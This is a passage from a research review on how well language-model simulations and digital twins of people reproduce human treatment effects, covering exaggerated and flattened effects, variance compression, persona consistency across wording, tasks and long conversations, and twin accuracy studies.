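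A model can also produce realistic answers and still get the treatment effect wrong. Suppose people average 4.0 on a seven-point scale in one condition and 4.2 in the other, while a model averages 3.9 and 4.3. Each of the model's averages is off by only 0.1, but its effect is twice the human one. Li (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used three models to simulate an experiment with 59,508 participants from 62 countries. The realism of the simulated answers correlated only weakly with the accuracy of the treatment effects. Choosing the models or prompts with the most realistic answers sometimes made the effects less accurate. Li found the same pattern in two further experiments with 20,785 participants.

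### When models respond too little

Exaggeration is far from universal. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) changed the meaning of 30 moral scenarios by altering a few words in each. Models and people had agreed almost perfectly on the original versions. In one scenario, a man who cut off a village elder's beard "to shame him" now did it "to shave him". The researchers asked 374 Americans to rate either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and gave four models the same task.

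| | Average change in rating | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2.20 | |
| Centaur | 1.25 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.18 | 0.54 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.75 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 | 0.19 |

These changes are in raw rating points, so all four models' ratings did change less than people's. People raised their rating of the beard-cutter from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini raised its rating only from −3.90 to −3.82. People gave 3.36 to someone who found an expensive briefcase and looked for its owner, and GPT-4o-mini gave him 3.64. When he looked for the briefcase's key instead, people's rating fell to −0.47 and the model's rose to 3.74.

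Schröder and colleagues argue that models generalise to text that looks similar, regardless of its meaning, and therefore cannot simulate human psychology in new situations. Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because they designed the rewordings to exploit this weakness and many are odd, such as closing a lift door on "an elderly mosquito". A model might treat such a word as a slip and rate what the writer probably meant, although the instructions warned that strange words were not errors. The models were also from 2025 or earlier, and the two larger open ones did much better than GPT-4o-mini. Still, a single word often changes what a real situation calls for. If a hospital changed "the doctor asks the pharmacist to check the dose" to "the doctor asks the pharmacist to skip the dose check", the pharmacist's digital twin would have to respond to the new meaning.

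Simulated effects can also be too small because a model's knowledge or reasoning is better than that of the people it imitates. In the same paper as their Milgram simulation, Aher and colleagues asked simulated crowds questions with numerical answers that few people know. People's guesses vary widely, though the median is often close to the truth. With larger models trained on human feedback, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, many simulated participants gave exactly the right number, which Aher and colleagues called the "hyper-accuracy distortion".

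This distortion affects what simulated people know rather than how they respond to circumstances, but it could easily reduce or eliminate a treatment effect. Suppose researchers mention an irrelevant high number before asking how long a river is. People who don't know the length may guess higher as a result. A simulated participant who knows the exact length wouldn't need to guess, so the amplification ratio would be zero. The ratio would also be zero for any other bias that a model avoids by reasoning well. Hullman and colleagues note that models often come closer than people to rational choice as economic theory defines it.

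Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025), in *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, show that models' answers can be unusually steady without being rational. They had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet play the seller in 60 rounds of an auction. In each round the seller sets a reserve price between 0 and 100, below which the item stays unsold. Each model simulated 40 sellers, each with a real person's age, gender and field of study. Human sellers in earlier experiments set an average price of 27.3, with a standard deviation of 23.3. The models' averages ranged from 16.1 to 23.4, and their standard deviations from 7.6 to 11.7, roughly a third to a half of the human figure.

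The models had not simply found the best price. If F(r) is the share of bidders who value the item below r, and f(r) is the corresponding density, profit is highest where

r × f(r) = 1 − F(r).

This gives about 42 and 63 for the two distributions of bidders in the experiment, however many bidders take part. The models' average prices were even further from these values than people's were. The models still earned about as much as people because competition between bidders usually determined the final price.

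*Why AI Still Makes Unpredictable Decisions*, a summary from Choudhary's university, NTU, adds that models react sharply to minor changes in a scenario, often more than people do. That would be direct evidence of exaggeration, but the summary gives no figures for it. The paper's abstract instead emphasises that the models settled on stable, cautious strategies by default. Instructions to seek or avoid risk changed their behaviour predictably but did not make it as varied as people's. The study is good evidence that models' behaviour varies less than people's but, on these figures, weak evidence that models overreact.

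### Less variation between simulated people

The most common explanation for large simulated effects is variance compression, meaning that simulated responses vary less than human ones. It clearly accounts for part of the effects' size. In Cui and colleagues' experiments, the narrower spread alone would multiply standardised effects by 1.8 to 2.1. Variance compression is also consistent with the many cases where simulations produced significant results and the human studies did not.

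But a narrower spread of answers can't explain effects that are too large in raw units, unless the model always gives its most likely answer. Cui and colleagues found effects of this kind, and GPT-4's excess in the survey experiments was probably in raw units too.

Making the answers more random is not a reliable remedy either. Feng and colleagues changed the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words and found that the pattern of prices stayed the same. In three repeated runs, the models' price sequences had correlations above .99. If Li is right, there is also little reason to expect that restoring a realistic spread of answers would improve the simulated treatment effects.

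### A detail that stands out

A person in an online study may skim the scenario, forget the crucial sentence or think about something else. A model processes every word of a prompt, which may contain only a few sentences besides the one that differs between conditions. This could make the raw difference between conditions larger in simulations than in human studies. Suppose the sentence shifts the answer by one point for everyone who takes it in, but only 60 percent of participants do. The average human effect is then 0.6 points. If the model's answer always shifts by one point, the amplification ratio is about 1.7. For a ratio of 2, half the participants would have to miss the sentence.

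If inattention is the cause, the ratio should fall towards 1 when researchers pay people to read carefully. It should also fall when they place the crucial detail in the middle of a long, busy description. If inattention does explain the gap, the model would still be wrong about people at work, even though it would not be exaggerating how attentive people respond. For example, a test prompt might tell the pharmacist's twin only about a prescription and an insistent doctor, while the pharmacist herself would meet that doctor among dozens of other prescriptions and several ringing phones.

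The same explanation can account for some of the flattening, because models easily miss a detail that hardly changes the text. Schröder and colleagues deliberately made their rewordings inconspicuous. They also cite research in which models ignored the word "transparent" in stories about what a character could see inside a container.

Cui and colleagues' procedure made the manipulated details more conspicuous. In pilot runs, the models sometimes missed the crucial framing or context, and the researchers then rewrote the prompts to highlight it. They adapted the prompts for 35.3 percent of the studies. A model that underreacted at first could therefore appear in the published results to reproduce or exaggerate the effect. GPT-4 exaggerated effects no more in the adapted studies than in the others, but the rewriting may still have enlarged them, since the adapted studies were the ones where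 the models had needed help.

A short prompt does not always lead to exaggeration. GPT-5.2 and Llama received the same brief prompts about the headlines, and only Llama greatly exaggerated the label's effect. If prominence causes exaggeration, how much it does so depends on the model.

### What the training text reports

Researchers publish striking results more often than null ones, and newspapers and textbooks repeat the most striking. A model trained on this writing might predict that most experimental manipulations have strong effects. Ordinary writing could have the same influence, since authors tend to mention that a character was late when the lateness matters to the story.

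Cui and colleagues found little sign that GPT-4 did better on studies from before the end of its training, as it should have if it had mainly memorized particular studies. It reproduced 75.0 percent of main effects from older studies and 68.2 percent from those published after 2022, a gap that could be due to chance. Free access to an article and its number of citations made no detectable difference either. GPT-4 also failed to give accurate information about the articles when asked directly. Ashokkumar and colleagues' result for unpublished experiments also suggests that models don't rely mainly on memorized studies.

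These checks test whether a model gets the effect right, though, not whether it makes the effect too large. Even if a model's training data included nothing about a new study, the model could have learned from thousands of others that interventions tend to succeed. It would then overestimate effects in old and new studies alike, which would fit the models' tendency to find effects where people showed none. To test this, researchers could compare amplification ratios for published and unpublished experiments by the same teams, or train two small models on the same text, with reports of null results removed for one of them. The existing evidence is compatible with this explanation but does little to distinguish it from others, because a prominent detail would also produce overestimates in new studies.

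### Training towards approved answers

After a model has learned to continue text, developers usually train it further to give answers that people approve of. This should shrink effects that depend on prejudice or selfishness, because the training discourages both. It could also exaggerate effects when only one condition has a clearly approved answer.

GPT-4's results fit the first prediction. It reproduced 41.5 percent of main effects in studies involving race and 76.8 percent in other studies. For gender, it reproduced 57.8 percent, compared with 74.3 percent in studies that didn't involve gender. Across all topics, GPT-4's correlations were on average 0.09 larger than the human ones. In Cui and colleagues' regression, this difference was 0.22 lower in studies involving race than in otherwise similar studies, so GPT-4's tendency to produce larger effects than people seems to disappear there.

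The original effects may have been smaller in the studies involving race, and smaller effects were much harder to reproduce. Cui and colleagues didn't adjust for effect size when they compared topics. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet reproduced nearly the same share of effects in those studies (77.8 percent) as in others (81.0 percent). Smaller original effects should have lowered Claude's rate too, so the problem seems to lie at least partly in GPT-4.

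There is less evidence that this kind of training causes exaggeration. In Zhou and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o distinguished sharply between fair and unfair splits. Training that favours fairness could explain this, but so could always giving the most likely answer. Schröder and colleagues cite a study by Garcia and colleagues in which reframing a moral scenario changed models' judgments more than people's. The cleanest test would be to run the same experiment on a model before and after its developers trained it on human approval.

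### Repetition of patterns already in the context

Language models tend to continue patterns in the text they have just received, including their own earlier answers. In a session with many steps, this should make a model slow to respond when circumstances change. It could also exaggerate an early difference between conditions, since a model that starts by refusing may keep refusing because its record is full of refusals. DeepSeek-V3 gave more shocks when Pihlakas and Dagohoy shortened its earlier replies to "PRESSED" and "REFUSE", which fits this account.

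The auction results fit it as well. Over all the rounds, GPT-4o's prices had an entropy of 1.43 bits, equivalent to choosing among fewer than three equally likely values, while people's prices had 5.08 bits, or about 34 values. Each simulated seller learned its profit after every round and could have kept repeating a price that seemed to work. But a model that worked out the same price anew each round would produce the same pattern, and Feng and colleagues' figures for the default version of the task don't show which happened.

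Repetition can't explain why simulated effects are generally too large, because Cui and colleagues showed each simulated participant only one condition, and Hoq and Weninger's prompts contained no earlier answers. Repetition matters more in long simulations. If a hospital tested a simulation of its pharmacist on 50 routine prescriptions in a row, the simulation might respond less to a dangerous 51st prescription than it would have at the start.

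### Do models exaggerate what people expect?

A language model learns how situations affect people largely from what people have written, so it might exaggerate effects that people expect and can describe, and understate effects that people do not notice in themselves. If so, a persuasive message would sway simulated participants more than real people, while a subtle change in how a choice is framed would hardly affect the simulated participants.

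The survey experiments support the first half of this hypothesis, since human forecasters and GPT-4 both overestimated the effects. But Bickley notes that combining their predictions was more accurate than using either alone, so their errors differed to some extent and GPT-4 was not simply reproducing human expectations. Several earlier results support the second half. In Wang and colleagues' experiment on gambles, every digital twin gave the same answer in both conditions. In Bose's tests, gpt-oss-120B never went along with a mistaken group unless the prompt named Asch's experiment.

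Other findings contradict both halves of this explanation. The models in Schröder and colleagues' study responded almost identically to shaming an elder and shaving him, though anyone can explain why shaming him is worse. People also expect money to influence behaviour, but in Zhou and colleagues' study incentives changed the models' stated willingness to help less than people's. Conversely, few people notice that they neglect background probabilities, but the standardised effect of that bias was 4.5 times as large in Wang and colleagues' twins as in people. Milgram's Yale students expected almost nobody to obey, but most of the simulated participants in Aher and colleagues' experiment obeyed.

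Some of these exceptions have plausible explanations. Obedience and the neglect of background probabilities are famous findings, so writers have described them at length even if people don't notice them in themselves. Part of the neglect of background probabilities may also come from variance compression. Simulated effects may depend more on how often people have written about an effect, and on whether the prompt makes the relevant detail plain, than on whether people expect the effect. This explanation fits more of the results, but it is easier to adjust after the fact, and nobody has tested it on effects chosen in advance.

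Ashokkumar and colleagues' archive could provide a first test because it contains human results, human forecasts and GPT-4's predictions. If models exaggerate what people expect, GPT-4 should overestimate effects most in the experiments where the human forecasters also overestimated them most. Testing the other half would require new data. Researchers could ask participants after each experiment what influenced their answers, then check whether the amplification ratio is lower for details that affected the answers but that few participants mentioned.

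## Does an assigned persona stay the same when the wording or context changes?

The experiments described so far changed the situation and measured how far the average answer moved. Researchers can also keep the persona fixed and test whether the model portrays it consistently when they repeat a question, reword the prompt, switch to another task, or continue the conversation. A real person's answers would change by a different amount in each case, so the same amount of inconsistency can be normal in one test and a serious fault in another.

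### Asking again

People almost never change their answer about the year they were born, but their opinions and judgments are much less steady. Ahn and colleagues' estimate of the noise in the Twin-2K-500 answers implies that people's deviations from the average answer would correlate at about .61 between two sessions, if the noise was independent and equally large in both. An imitation model whose opinions correlated at that level would be about as steady as people are, but it should give the same year of birth almost every time.

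*PICON* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026) tested whether personas stay consistent about facts. The method comes from police interrogation, where linked questions tend to expose contradictions in an invented identity. An automated interviewer asked each persona ten questions about matters such as year of birth, main activity and number of children. It then asked 40 follow-up questions that built on earlier answers, and finally repeated the first ten. Kim and colleagues interviewed ten personas from each of eight persona systems, and gave 63 people the same interview.

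When the ten questions were repeated in the same session, most systems answered about as consistently as people or more so. People scored slightly below perfect because some gave replies like "I already answered that", which the automatic evaluator counted as inconsistent. Three systems did much worse, although their earlier answers were still in their context. One persona's year of birth changed from 1999 to 1944.

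Kim and colleagues also asked the ten questions in a new session, where the system could not see its earlier answers. The first column of the table shows how often the answers matched. For the second column, they turned off the random choice of words and shuffled the questions. The last two columns come from the long interview.

| | Same answer in a fresh session | Same answer, no randomness, questions shuffled | Answers that contradicted nothing earlier | Questions properly answered |
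|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | | | 94% | 86% |
| DeepPersona | 92% | 95% | 98% | 62% |
| Human Simulacra | 87% | 91% | 88% | 74% |
| Nemotron | 84% | 89% | 97% | 71% |
| Descriptive Persona | 82% | 83% | 97% | 60% |
| Twin-2K-500 | 79% | 83% | 98% | 38% |
| OpenCharacter | 59% | 40% | 54% | 11% |
| Character.ai | 55% | | 75% | 81% |
| Consistent LLM | 31% | 15% | 96% | 20% |

There is no human figure for fresh sessions, but on facts like these it would surely be close to 100 percent, so even the best system fell short. The first five systems in the table all ran on Gemini 3 Flash, so the differences between them come from how they describe the persona and feed it to the model. Missing information is one likely cause of the mismatches. If a persona doesn't mention children, the model has to invent an answer when asked about them, and it may invent a different one next time.

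In the second column, the randomness is turned off, so a model given exactly the same text should give nearly the same answer. The remaining mismatches, between 5 and 17 percent for these five systems, must therefore come mostly from the order of the questions, which has nothing to do with how many children someone has.

Consistent LLM did worst, although its developers had trained it specifically to keep its personas consistent. It often gave replies that were unrelated to the question, which are unlikely to match. This also explains its apparently excellent score for avoiding contradictions, since replies with little substance contain little to contradict. Kim and colleagues conclude that no system matched people overall. Five of the eight contradicted themselves less often than people did, but they fell short mainly because they dodged questions.

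### Rewording the persona or the question

A researcher can reword either the persona or the question put to it. Rewording the persona of our pharmacist's digital twin without changing its meaning should have no effect on the twin's answers, because the pharmacist herself doesn't change when somebody rewrites her job description. Rewording the question might change her answer, and the twin's answer should then change as much as hers does.

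*Stable Personas* suggests that rewording a persona hardly matters. Seven models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, played people with low, moderate or high levels of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Each prompt described the symptoms in ordinary sentences, in a paraphrase of those sentences, or as ratings on a seven-point scale. Every combination ran 50 times, each time in a fresh conversation. The model wrote an account of a typical workday and filled in a symptom questionnaire scored from 0 to 36. GPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro also rated every account without seeing the persona. The persona explained 92.3 percent of the variance in the questionnaire scores and 89.5 percent in the ratings, while the format of the prompt explained less than 1 percent.

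The first figure is so high largely because the personas were far apart, with average questionnaire scores of 1.2, 18.5 and 29.0. Those averages have a variance of about 131, while the scores for any one persona, across all models, prompts and runs, had a variance of about 8. Persona therefore accounts for 131/139, or 94 percent, of the total variance, which is close to the published figure even though this calculation omits the runs without a persona. If the personas had been a fifth as far apart and nothing else had changed, their variance would have been about 5 and their share only 39 percent. Two careful pharmacists differ far less than people at opposite ends of a clinical scale, so this study doesn't show whether a model would keep them distinct.

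The format also had a large effect on the moderate persona, despite its small share. That persona averaged 21.1 when the prompt used sentences and 15.1 when it used ratings, a gap more than half the distance between the moderate and high personas. But ratings raised the high persona's score by about two points, and the low persona's score had little room to change. The statistical model applied a single shift per format to all personas, so these opposite effects partly cancelled. Some of the six-point gap may reflect a real difference in meaning, because a middling number and a word such as "sometimes" don't necessarily describe the same amount. The paraphrase is a cleaner test, and it lowered the moderate score by only 1.8 points.

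The layout of the question can affect results more than the wording of the persona. In *Persona Non Grata*, Guerra-Solano and Li (2026) had five small models answer about 5,000 multiple-choice questions under 41 personas, such as a biologist, a lawyer or a young person. They tested 48 settings, combining four ways of stating the persona, four question layouts and three levels of randomness. The question layout affected the results most, and the level of randomness usually affected them least.

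Accuracy differed between two randomly chosen settings by an average of 6.6 percentage points for Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 1.0 for the larger Qwen2.5-7B. Individual answers varied more than overall accuracy. Of the questions Qwen2.5-14B answered correctly in at least one setting, it answered only 47 percent correctly in all 48. This measure is strict, because even a model with a 99 percent chance of answering each question correctly in each setting, independently, would answer only about 62 percent (0.99⁴⁸) correctly in all 48.

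The best and worst personas changed between a stable setting and an unstable one, which is more worrying for anyone comparing personas. A researcher who tried only one layout might have credited a persona with an advantage that came from the formatting. But Guerra-Solano and Li measured the personas' accuracy, not their behavior, and their largest model had 14 billion parameters. Schwager and colleagues' tests of equivalent prompts also used models no larger than that. We can't tell from either result how much rewording affects current large models.

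### Switching the task

A person who fills in a questionnaire, writes an essay and chats about music won't reveal the same things each time. Mischel observed that trait questionnaires only weakly predict what people do in a particular situation. In adults with ADHD, self-reported symptoms agree only moderately with reports from people who know them. An imitation that matched perfectly across all these tasks would probably be more consistent than a real person.

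Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, gave five open models 44 short personas. These described a mood (happy or sad), an occupation, a political position or a combination of personality traits. Each persona answered a survey, wrote essays and social media posts, replied to single open questions, and replied again after a follow-up. GPT-4o read everything except the surveys and guessed the writer's mood, occupation, politics and personality. Reusens and colleagues then calculated how scattered the labels were:

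scatter = −Σ p log p / log k,

where p is the share of responses with a given label and k is the number of possible labels. The result is 0 if every response has the same label and 1 if the labels are evenly spread. With two labels, a split of 92 to 8 gives about 0.4.

For the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, scatter was 0.07 for an assigned mood, 0.23 for an occupation, 0.27 for personality and 0.40 for politics. Traits the persona did not mention could be much more scattered. For example, political labels had a scatter of 0.79 when the persona specified only a mood. Surveys, essays and posts gave the most consistent results. In the two conversational tasks, specified traits were not significantly more consistent than unspecified ones.

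Much of the scatter in that last result comes from responses that didn't reveal the character's politics. One of the questions was about music, and naming a favourite band usually doesn't reveal a socialist's views on taxation. When GPT-4o was unsure of its guess, Reusens and colleagues counted the response as evenly split between the labels, so a character who never mentioned politics scored the same as one who kept changing sides. Asking a follow-up question made the characters slightly more consistent, presumably because they had more chance to show who they were. A fairer test would count contradictions separately from missing evidence.

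The study gives better evidence about how models fill in traits that a persona leaves unspecified. Unless assigned other traits, the models usually sounded happy, agreeable, conscientious and open to new things. They also added stereotypes. For example, Qwen2.5 32B sounded extroverted in every occupation except economist. Some assigned traits were hard for the models to maintain in any task, especially antagonism and carelessness, which run against their usual manner.

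### Lengthening the conversation

People's behaviour changes as they get tired, bored or more relaxed during a conversation. Over longer periods, though, they tend to return to their own average, as Fleeson's subjects did.

In a second experiment, *Stable Personas* followed its ADHD characters through 18-turn conversations with a neutral partner who asked simple questions. Between the sixth and eighteenth turns, the high persona's average questionnaire score rose by only 0.2 points and the moderate persona's stayed the same. But the three raters' scores for symptoms visible in the text fell from 17.5 to 14.0 for the high persona and from 13.2 to 10.8 for the moderate one. The high persona's score fell the most with GPT 5.1, by 5.5 points, and fell by only 1.6 with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

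The raters judged the whole conversation up to each point, so the later ratings still included the early turns. If they weighted every turn equally, the last six turns alone would have scored about 11.4 for the high persona, a fall of roughly six points instead of 3.5. But the scores may have fallen because the topic moved to matters where the symptoms had no reason to appear, or because the raters judged long texts differently from short ones. The raters also agreed with one another less as the conversations grew longer.

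In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3 27B, play eight fictional characters, such as HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, for more than 100 rounds. Some conversations were interviews about the character's life. Others were ordinary requests, such as a recipe for shortbread or a plan for a trip to Lyon. The researchers cut each conversation at ten points and asked the same test questions after every cut, so any change in the answers had to come from the preceding conversation rather than from a change in the questions.

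The models played their characters less faithfully as both kinds of conversation went on, and the decline was generally faster when the user was asking for practical help. Their measured personalities moved away from those of the fictional characters and towards the ones they showed without a persona. Their wording shifted the same way, and by the end Luz de Araujo and colleagues found 41 percent fewer word patterns that distinguished a character's answers from the model's ordinary ones. Larger models lost less of the character, but even the largest lost some. Every conversation fitted well within the amount of text the model could process, so a lack of room does not explain the decline.

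Conversations this long are rare, and a vampire helping with shortbread is an unusual test case, but the direction of the change is still informative. The models drifted back to being a helpful assistant, rather than becoming erratic as a confused person might. If the hospital's twin spent a whole shift answering routine questions, it might be less like the pharmacist and more like an assistant by the evening, a change that her own fatigue would not cause in her.

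### Does the persona decide anything?

A character can stay recognisable and still have little influence on what happens. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested for that influence one decision at a time. They took 40 recent stories and unpublished scripts, stopped each one partway through, and had a model play the main characters from there. They tested six models released in 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Whenever a character made a choice with consequences, they reran that moment without the persona, meaning the description of the character's traits, relationships and goals. The model still had the character's name, location, memories of events and the story so far.

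A separate model sorted each action into one of five steps: yielding, holding back, pressing on, openly opposing someone, or crossing a line through means such as force, theft or deception. It also read the persona, without seeing the character's actions, and listed the step or steps the persona would support. Zhang and colleagues analysed 2,824 decisions by characters who had stayed recognisable in interviews during the story.

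The characters acted within their persona's range in 80 to 86 percent of these decisions, depending on the model. But in 72 to 81 percent, the model also acted within that range without a persona. Adding the persona demonstrably brought the action into range in only 7 percent of decisions with Gemini and 16 to 18 percent with the other models. When the model's action without a persona was out of range, adding the persona brought it into range 36 percent of the time in Gemini and 54 to 68 percent in the other five models.

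When the models departed from a persona, they usually made the character act more cautiously. When the persona called for crossing a line, the character did something milder in 20 percent of cases. When it called for open opposition, the character followed it in 85 percent of cases and did something milder in 8 percent. Models without a persona chose open opposition in 70 percent of cases. Open opposition is closer than crossing a line to what a pharmacist needs when a senior doctor insists on an unsafe dose.

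These figures probably understate the persona's effect. The story so far included the character's earlier actions, so a model could infer some of the personality even after the researchers removed the description. The five steps are also too broad to capture many differences, since two people can oppose a doctor in very different ways. Chance has the opposite effect on the figures, because a second run with the same persona might also have landed on a different step. Without such repeat runs, we can't say how much of the 7 to 18 percent is due to the persona.

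Caution also affected whole stories. Only seven of the 240 simulated continuations ended with a goal achieved, whereas 39 of the 40 human authors resolved their central conflict. But authors set out to write endings, and real people leave many conflicts unresolved, so the comparison is better evidence of how the models differ from fiction than of how they differ from people.

### Why the results seem to conflict

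*Stable Personas* found that a persona explains over 90 percent of the variance, while *ANIMASK* found that adding one changes fewer than one decision in five. Both can be right because the first figure compares personas that the researchers deliberately made very different, and the second compares each persona with no persona. When a persona matches what the model would have done anyway, the model can follow it faithfully without changing its decision.

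Questionnaires also make consistency easy. The ADHD personas described symptoms and the questionnaire covered the same symptoms, so a model could answer by restating its instructions, which were still in the prompt at the eighteenth turn. Describing a workday is harder, because the model has to turn "easily distracted" into a missed meeting or a half-written email. The two measures can differ widely. In the runs without a persona, the models gave themselves an average of 14.7 points on the questionnaire, but raters scored the symptoms in their writing at only 2.2.

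The same gap appeared in one of Zhang and colleagues' stories. A character played by Claude Sonnet 5 said in every interview that she put her own supremacy above any moral restraint, and she scored 100 out of 100 for her traits. But when the plot called for force, she backed away, as the model did without her persona. Across all the characters, interview scores were almost unrelated to how often the persona changed a decision, with correlations between −0.22 and +0.09. The researchers had already excluded characters who did badly in the interviews, which makes a correlation harder to detect. Still, the result is a good reason not to use interviews to predict how a twin will act.

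How stable a persona appears also depends on how much it differs from the model's usual behaviour. The low-ADHD persona hardly changed over 18 turns, but it had almost no symptoms to begin with. Models sustain cheerful characters more easily than antagonistic ones. A careful, polite pharmacist resembles the assistant that developers train the model to be, so her twin could pass every consistency test without imitating her at all. The hospital would learn more by testing whether the twin keeps her unusual traits, such as a blunt manner with consultants or a willingness to bend a rule that most of her colleagues follow.

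### Does inconsistency mean too much sensitivity?

These findings may not show that imitation models are too easily moved by circumstances. A model playing a person does change when someone reorders the questions, switches the task or keeps talking, but this is excessive only if the real person's character would have stayed the same across those settings. If the model did respond to its surroundings more than the person would, we should also expect it to give way too easily under pressure.

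People also change between settings, so the first step is too strong. Many of those changes form an if-then profile, in which a person responds in the same way whenever a situation recurs. A pharmacist may be consistently firm with junior doctors and gentle with frightened patients, and a twin that spoke to everyone in the same tone would be a worse imitation of her. The last step doesn't follow either, as an invented example shows. Suppose she reviews ten borderline prescriptions in a calm hour and ten similar ones while a doctor presses her to approve them, then repeats both reviews a month later. Five possible twins do both reviews under each of two equivalent wordings of their persona. The table gives the number of refusals out of ten.

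| | Calm, first time or wording | Doctor insists, first time or wording | Calm, second time or wording | Doctor insists, second time or wording | Average change when the doctor insists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist | 9 | 6 | 9 | 6 | −3 |
| Twin A | 9 | 6 | 9 | 6 | −3 |
| Twin B | 9 | 9 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Twin C | 9 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| Twin D | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Twin E | 9 | 2 | 9 | 2 | −7 |

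Twins A, B and C each have two scores of 9 and two of 6, so a consistency measure based only on the spread would rate them equally. Yet A behaves exactly like the pharmacist, B responds to the wording and ignores the doctor, and C responds to the doctor in opposite ways under the two wordings. D would score highest on any consistency measure, although it misses the effect of the doctor entirely. Only E is too sensitive to the situation, and its behaviour is perfectly repeatable.

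An imitation is therefore inconsistent only if its responses change with details that shouldn't matter, or if it responds differently when the same situation returns. Even the second test requires a comparison with people, because their own reactions don't always repeat. If the pharmacist refused nine prescriptions in one calm hour and seven in the next, the model imitating her should be allowed to vary by about as much.

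By this standard, the changed biographical facts in fresh sessions are clear faults, and so are the shifts caused by paraphrasing a persona. But these faults come from noise and wording, and we can't tell from them whether models respond too strongly to a real change in circumstances. They can even make the standardised effect of such a change look smaller, because they widen the spread of answers.

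The differences between tasks are harder to judge. Some would be expected in real people too, since a person discussing music may have no reason to mention politics. To count the rest as errors, researchers would have to give real people the same survey, essay and chat, and see how much of each person's character shows in each task.

Drift in long conversations fits neither category neatly. The character fades in much the same direction each time, but that pattern comes from the model rather than the persona. Drift could also make a twin more or less sensitive to the situation. A twin that slid back towards a cautious assistant might become harder to pressure into approving a dangerous dose, or it might become more likely to agree with the insistent doctor. None of these studies measured the same treatment effect early and late in a conversation, so we don't know which happens.

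A stronger version of the argument is that a model that reacts to trivial changes in its prompt might react to every change, including meaningful ones. The evidence for this is mixed, and a model can evidently react to trivial details yet miss important ones. Naming Asch's experiment made gpt-oss-120B go from not conforming at all to conforming far more than people do. But the models that Schröder and colleagues tested barely reacted when a few words reversed the meaning of a moral scenario. *ANIMASK* also suggests that models react too little in at least one respect, because its characters held back when the story and their personality called for drastic action.

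Researchers could test whether a persona's reaction is stable by presenting calm and pressured versions of the same scene under several equivalent wordings, in several fresh sessions, and both early and late in a conversation. If the difference between the calm and pressured responses stays roughly the same size throughout, the imitation has a stable reaction. Researchers would still need to measure the person being imitated to find out whether that person reacts the same way.

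## Is a model of one person moved more or less than that person?

A direct test would put a person and their digital twin in the same situations and compare how much each one's responses change. Several research groups have compared people with their twins, some with more than a thousand people, but most compared answers given at one moment. We therefore know much more about how well a twin matches a person's opinions than about how well it matches the way that person changes.

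### How researchers build a twin

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built twins of 1,052 American adults from interviews. An automated voice system interviewed each person for about two hours about their life story and their views on current issues, and asked follow-up questions based on their answers. Participants also answered the core of the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances. They filled in a personality questionnaire, played five economic games for real money and took part in five published experiments. Two weeks later they repeated the same measures.

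To make a twin, Park and colleagues put a person's interview transcript, survey answers or both into a prompt and told the model to imitate that person. They left out the answers they wanted to predict. They first released the study in 2024, but its current version uses Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model much newer than the models in most twin studies.

Twin-2K-500 used questionnaires instead, asking 2,058 Americans more than 500 questions in four sessions. The questions covered personality, reasoning, economic preferences and classic experiments on biases. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) used the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey that has run since 1984 and was not designed for building twins. Three open models received up to 766 answers from each of 500 people, and the models then had to predict 183 others. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi,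 Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) used much less data, only the Facebook posts of 125 people, with an average of about 870 words per person.

A thousand twins built this way are one model given a thousand different files. If a file has no information about how the person behaves under pressure, the twin's behaviour under pressure has to come from the model.

### How close are the answers?

Park and colleagues' twins, given both the interview and the survey answers, matched 72.8 percent of people's General Social Survey answers. When people answered again two weeks later, they matched 79.5 percent of their own answers, so the twins did about 92 percent as well as the people themselves. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) notes that the 85 percent often quoted from the 2024 version is also a ratio of this kind, not the share of answers that matched.

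Such ratios overstate how well a twin models a person, because much of the score requires no knowledge of that person. Predicting the most common answer for everyone would match 59.3 percent of answers, which is 75 percent of the benchmark. The twins closed about two-thirds of the gap between that 59.3 percent and people's own consistency.

Wang and colleagues report that in the first test of Twin-2K-500, the twins were 71.7 percent accurate, or about 88 percent of people's retest consistency, and reproduced about half of the behavioural effects. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share an article or apply for a job. They preregistered the studies and ran the twins on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model.

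Accuracy is 1 minus the average gap between a person's answer and their twin's, as a fraction of the scale. The correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers than other people had twins that gave higher answers than other twins.

| What produced the answers | Accuracy | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4.1, told nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
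| GPT-4.1, told 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4.1, told over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The 500 answers made the twins no more accurate than demographics did, but they raised the correlation by about a third. The two measures can differ this much because accuracy rewards being near people's answers, while correlation rewards telling people apart. Suppose four people rate something from 1 to 7:

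| Invented example | Ratings | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4, 5, 5, 6 | | |
| Twins that all give the typical answer | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.92 | none |
| Twins in the right order but too low | 2, 3, 3, 4 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

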